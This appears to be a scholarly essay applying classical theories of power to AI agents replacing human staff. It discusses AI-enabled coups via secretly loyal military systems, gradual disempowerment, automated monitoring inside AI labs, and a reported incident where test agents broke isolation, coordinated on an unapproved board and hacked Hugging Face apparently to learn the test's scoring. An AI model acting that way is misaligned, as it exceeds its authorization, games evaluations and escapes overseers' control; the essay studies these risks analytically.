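Weber defines power as the chance of getting one's way, which makes the problem harder. By that definition, the company already has some coercive power at three in the morning, when it is only processing insurance claims, while a company of clerks doing the same work has none. An army in peacetime also has power that it isn't using, but its neighbours can estimate that power by counting its barracks. Anyone who classified the AI company by what it was doing at that hour would call it an insurance contractor, and that classification would be wrong by the end of the day.

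This argument weakens Mann's position more than Runciman's or Giddens's, because Mann requires each kind of power to have its own organization, or at least relies on separate networks to show that his four sources are real. Runciman and Giddens don't require this. Runciman can say that the company holds some of the means of production, persuasion and coercion at once, and still count three kinds of power. Giddens can say that the company commands equipment and uses it at different times to affect different people.

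Even against Mann, the example does not establish a fifth source of power, but it suggests that his four might become harder to tell apart within a single organization. The feudal estate offers only limited reassurance, because a lord's tenants could not plough and fight on the same day, and his neighbours could see them arm.

People can also keep the kinds of power apart on purpose. An army could run its AI agents on its own computers under its own officers, and a law could forbid companies that sell office services to train their models for attack. Mann's separate networks would then survive, but they would depend on somebody enforcing those rules, whereas in the past they stayed separate partly because it took time to train a clerk as a soldier.

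## Power over people when machines replace staff

Weber, Runciman, Giddens and Mann all assume that large-scale power depends on other people's compliance. A ruler who wants an army, for example, has to find people willing to fight, and any of them may refuse. If AI agents could do the work of officials, guards and soldiers, a ruler would need far fewer people to comply, and the four theorists' accounts of power might no longer hold.

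### Why rulers have needed a staff

Weber (1919) argues in *Politics as a Vocation* that rulers stay in power partly because people believe in their right to rule, on the basis of tradition, the law or the ruler's extraordinary personal gifts. To govern continuously, a ruler also needs a staff that obeys and material resources such as money, buildings, weapons and horses. Social honour and material rewards, such as a vassal's fief or a civil servant's salary, keep the staff loyal. Weber calls the fear of losing them "the final and decisive basis" of the staff's solidarity with the ruler.

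Weber classifies states by whether a ruler's staff own the equipment they use. A feudal vassal brought his own weapons and provisions to war and paid for the courts in his district, so his lord could not easily do without him. Rulers tried to escape this dependence by governing through slaves, household servants and commoners without property, who had no independent power. The modern state completed the process, since no official now owns the money he pays out or the weapons he controls. AI agents would take this further, because the staff themselves would become part of the equipment. Weber does not consider that possibility. The staff he describes were people, and even a sultan's slaves could run away, take bribes or conspire against him.

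Giddens generalizes this leverage into a principle he calls the "dialectic of control". Power over people depends on their active compliance, so even the weakest subordinates can find ways to influence those above them. Studies of prisons, for example, describe bargains that administrators have to strike with inmates to rule effectively. Giddens adds that an organization tends to become more volatile when its leaders depend on controlling a large part of their subordinates' lives.

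Mann is less hopeful about subordinates. In his 1986 volume he argues that most people obey the few at the top because they lack an organization of their own through which to refuse together. But the few also need an organization, made up of people who obey them. Runciman's warrior likewise acquires an institutional role only once he has a permanent retinue, whose members could presumably desert him.

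### A coup without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Their argument has four main premises.

1. People who try to seize power illegally need help from many others, who may refuse.
2. AI systems will eventually be able to do the work of these helpers, including fighting.
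3. The people who build or command the systems can make them loyal to a leader instead of the law. A head of state might do this openly while replacing officials. The head of an AI project might do it secretly, in military systems that pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
4. A few executives or officials may have the most capable systems to themselves, which would give them a large advantage in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

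History supports the first premise. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. A plot that needs many helpers is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about it independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that *n* people all keep quiet is then 0.99 to the power of *n*, which is about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 people and 82 percent for 20. The 1 percent is invented, and real conspirators influence one another, but replacing most of the helpers with machines would make secrecy much easier.

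AI agents would also make refusals less independent, because copies of one model would probably respond alike to an unlawful order that human soldiers may each judge differently. The whole force might refuse if the developer had successfully trained the model to refuse such orders, but if someone had trained it to obey one man, there might be no refusals for his opponents to rely on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to enforce rules against misuse and check their systems for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

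The second premise is a forecast, and the fourth depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. The third is the most doubtful, because it requires developers to control their systems very precisely. A leader who had dismissed his human staff would have to trust the machines completely, since he would have few people left to stop them if they did something he had not ordered.

### A state that no longer needs its people

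Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similarly bleak conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anyone plots. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's wishes fairly well partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and willing to cooperate.

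The argument is that if AI replaces human labour and thought, the need for people's cooperation disappears, and their deliberate influence weakens too, because strikers and taxpayers have less to withhold. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may produce those results more efficiently. We also cannot count on one system to correct another, because a company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to command resources or influence what happens to them.

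Citing Giddens, Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that people's actions influence the social systems that in turn shape their future. Their argument resembles his dialectic of control, applied to a whole society. They note that governments need taxpayers and cannot badly mistreat the groups from which they recruit soldiers. Officials can apply a harsh law gently. States that depend on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

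But dependence has often failed to protect people. Caribbean planters in the eighteenth century could produce no sugar without enslaved workers, yet gave them no political rights. The workers' leverage became decisive only when they organized, as in the revolt that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791. Mann's point about organization explains this better than dependence alone. Conversely, Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy, because its voters and parties already controlled the state when companies found the oil.

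Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and pay other taxes. They acknowledge that nobody has ever seen these systems run without people. The argument is therefore hard to refute with historical examples, but history also offers no direct evidence for its most important step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI came to do most of a state's work but stalled before it could do the rest, the people still doing that work could refuse to do it.

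The two arguments differ on who ends up with power, which in a successful coup is the coup's leader. Gradual disempowerment might benefit a few owners at first, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could effectively pass to AI systems. They write that such systems, "if successfully controlled", do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to rulers. A ruler who wanted these advantages would therefore need the same kind of control over AI as the leader of a coup.

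### How much of the work AI does already

AI companies are a good source of evidence because they use their own systems early and heavily. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, though counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI was doubling the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

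In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents replaced some of the work of human researchers, but not all of it. The task was to find ways for a weaker AI model to reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much each team closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of AI agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

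In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing figures regularly. The figures use a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from 0, for work done without AI, to 5, for work AI does without a human. At level 4, the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. (A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, puts the starting point at 1 percent in March.) More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction.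 None of the measured work had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

About 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Some blocked actions may be minor, so this does not measure how often agents seriously misbehaved. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human, according to Mint. Anthropic's managers therefore rely on machines for supervision as well as for the work.

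OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

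Outsiders have struggled to check such claims. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. METR considered a survey of how staff used the model weak evidence, partly because it was small and people rarely answer such questions accurately. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

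Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data for a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Before METR published the study as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. The public therefore has good reason to believe that AI does a lot of the work at these companies, but cannot tell with much confidence how few people the companies could operate with.

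These figures support a weaker claim than either *AI-Enabled Coups* or *Gradual Disempowerment* makes. AI agents have reduced the number of people needed for a given amount of software work, but the remaining people are still necessary. Anthropic expects a company of 100 people to be increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. Each of the 100 would then be harder to replace, as the researchers who signed the letter on pacing AI may be now. But an executive would have to win over only 100 people, which is easier to do with money and flattery. The 100 might also find it harder to organize a refusal if they rarely need each other's help. One Anthropic employee says work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans", and regrets that people now ask Claude for help instead.

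The evidence comes from software research, where machines can test much of the work immediately. It is harder to automate the work of an official who decides whether a family is telling the truth, or of a soldier who holds a street. These companies' figures are therefore weak evidence of how soon a state could replace either.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had not authorized the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

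OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored rather than at stealing the answers. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the discovery. According to The Business Times, OpenAI said in September that it would start publishing regular reports on unauthorized AI behaviour, and disclosed six cases.

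Throughout the attack, OpenAI controlled who could use its models and on what terms, but not what its AI agents did. It could still stop them, although it traced the attack only a week after the attack ended. A developer that can always shut its systems down but cannot always direct them has power over its customers, but much less of the reliable command that a coup would require.

Human staffs have also disobeyed their rulers. In September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army staged an explosion on a railway and began to occupy Manchuria without their government's approval. Historians conclude that the government had lost control of part of its army, not that it had no power. The officers wanted promotion and honour, and ministers could in principle have withheld both. AI agents have no salary or rank to lose, so they lack the interests that Weber thought tied a staff to its ruler. The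 "rewards" that developers speak of in training are scores they use to adjust a model, not wages they could later stop paying.

The break-in is a single case from a test in which the AI agents were meant to hack something, so it does not show that agents processing tax returns would attack another ministry. But anyone who replaced soldiers with AI agents would use them for similarly aggressive work, so the case is more relevant to coups than to offices. It makes the third premise of the coup argument less plausible for today's systems, though developers may get better at controlling them.

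This is little comfort to those who would be subject to such a ruler. The people he had dismissed would have lost their leverage whether or not his AI agents obeyed him. Nobody else could restrain him if the agents obeyed, and perhaps nobody could restrain the agents if they disobeyed.

### Agents that are not human

Giddens counts every human being as an agent, but adds that "not all agents are human beings". He does not specify the others in this passage, but he may have meant organizations, since he goes on to write of relations between "actors or collectivities of actors". He says that being an agent means being able to make a difference to the world, and that whoever can do this has power. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face easily meet this condition, but it is broad enough to include floods too.

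Giddens also expects agents to keep track of what they are doing in light of what they know about social conventions, and often to be able to explain it. AI agents can produce plans and explanations, and the ones in July exchanged thousands of messages. His definition cannot settle the dispute over whether they understand conventions or only behave as if they do.

If AI agents are agents in Giddens's full sense, the dialectic of control applies to them. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI agents would still depend on subordinates who might not comply, and the July attack would be closer to a mutiny. If AI agents are only equipment, the attack was an accident, however elaborate, and the ruler would have escaped the dialectic of control with his staff, though he might still need his subjects to comply.

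AI agents may hold an intermediate position between staff and inert equipment, as animals do. Weber lists horses with money and buildings as material means of administration, and nobody counts them as officials. Yet a horse can bolt or refuse a jump, and a cavalry officer has to train it and respect its limits. AI agents are in some respects much harder to predict than horses, because they investigate how they are being judged. But so far neither horses nor AI agents have won concessions in return for cooperation, as Giddens's prisoners do. OpenAI contained its AI agents and paused some training without bargaining with them.

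For classifying power, AI agents are therefore still better described as unreliable equipment than as a staff. That would change if, to get the work done, developers had to start giving AI systems something the systems sought. Developers would then depend on the systems' compliance much as prison administrators depend on inmates' compliance, whether or not the systems were conscious.

### Where the strain falls

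When machines replace staff, the four lists of kinds of power and the broadest definitions of power still mostly apply, but the theorists' claims about obedience and organization are harder to apply.

Weber's definition of power still applies when machines replace staff, because the ruler still gets his way. Class, status and party also still describe groups. Organized domination is harder to apply, because it requires a staff conditioned to obey. If machines could keep people out of a building, freeze their money and stop them from travelling, a ruler would depend less on anyone's belief that he had a right to command. More of his rule would be power without authority, which Weber considered too shapeless to sort into types. Weber's most detailed work, on why people accept commands, would then explain less about such a state than about one run by human staff, such as ancient Egypt.

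Mann's general definition of power also still applies, but his accounts of how organizations exercise power fit less well. Authoritative power requires subordinates who consciously obey, and Mann defines military power as the social organization of lethal violence. An army of machines under six officers could be as deadly as any other army but would involve very little social organization. Mann could drop the word "social" and keep his four sources of power, but he would then have to explain how a network of people differs from a few people with a lot of equipment. He has rarely needed to do this because large forces have always required many people.

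Runciman's categories of means of production, persuasion and coercion apply best when machines replace staff, because machines can operate the same means. His concept of roles applies less well. The warrior became a chief because his followers' places around him also became roles, with rewards and duties that outlasted the people who held them. If AI agents took those places, there would still be a chief, but fewer roles would take part in the competition that drives social evolution in Runciman's theory.

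Giddens's definition of power as the ability to intervene in events is the easiest to keep, because it does not require anyone's obedience. Replacing staff with machines conflicts with his further claim that control over others always leaves them some leverage. The claim could still be true of subjects, who can hide, emigrate or sabotage a data centre, but it would be much weaker if nobody needed their work. Whether his two kinds of resources, allocative and authoritative, cover command over AI also depends on what AI agents are. If developers ever had to bargain with AI systems, their command over those systems would be neither kind, unless Giddens dropped the word "human" from his definition of authoritative resources.
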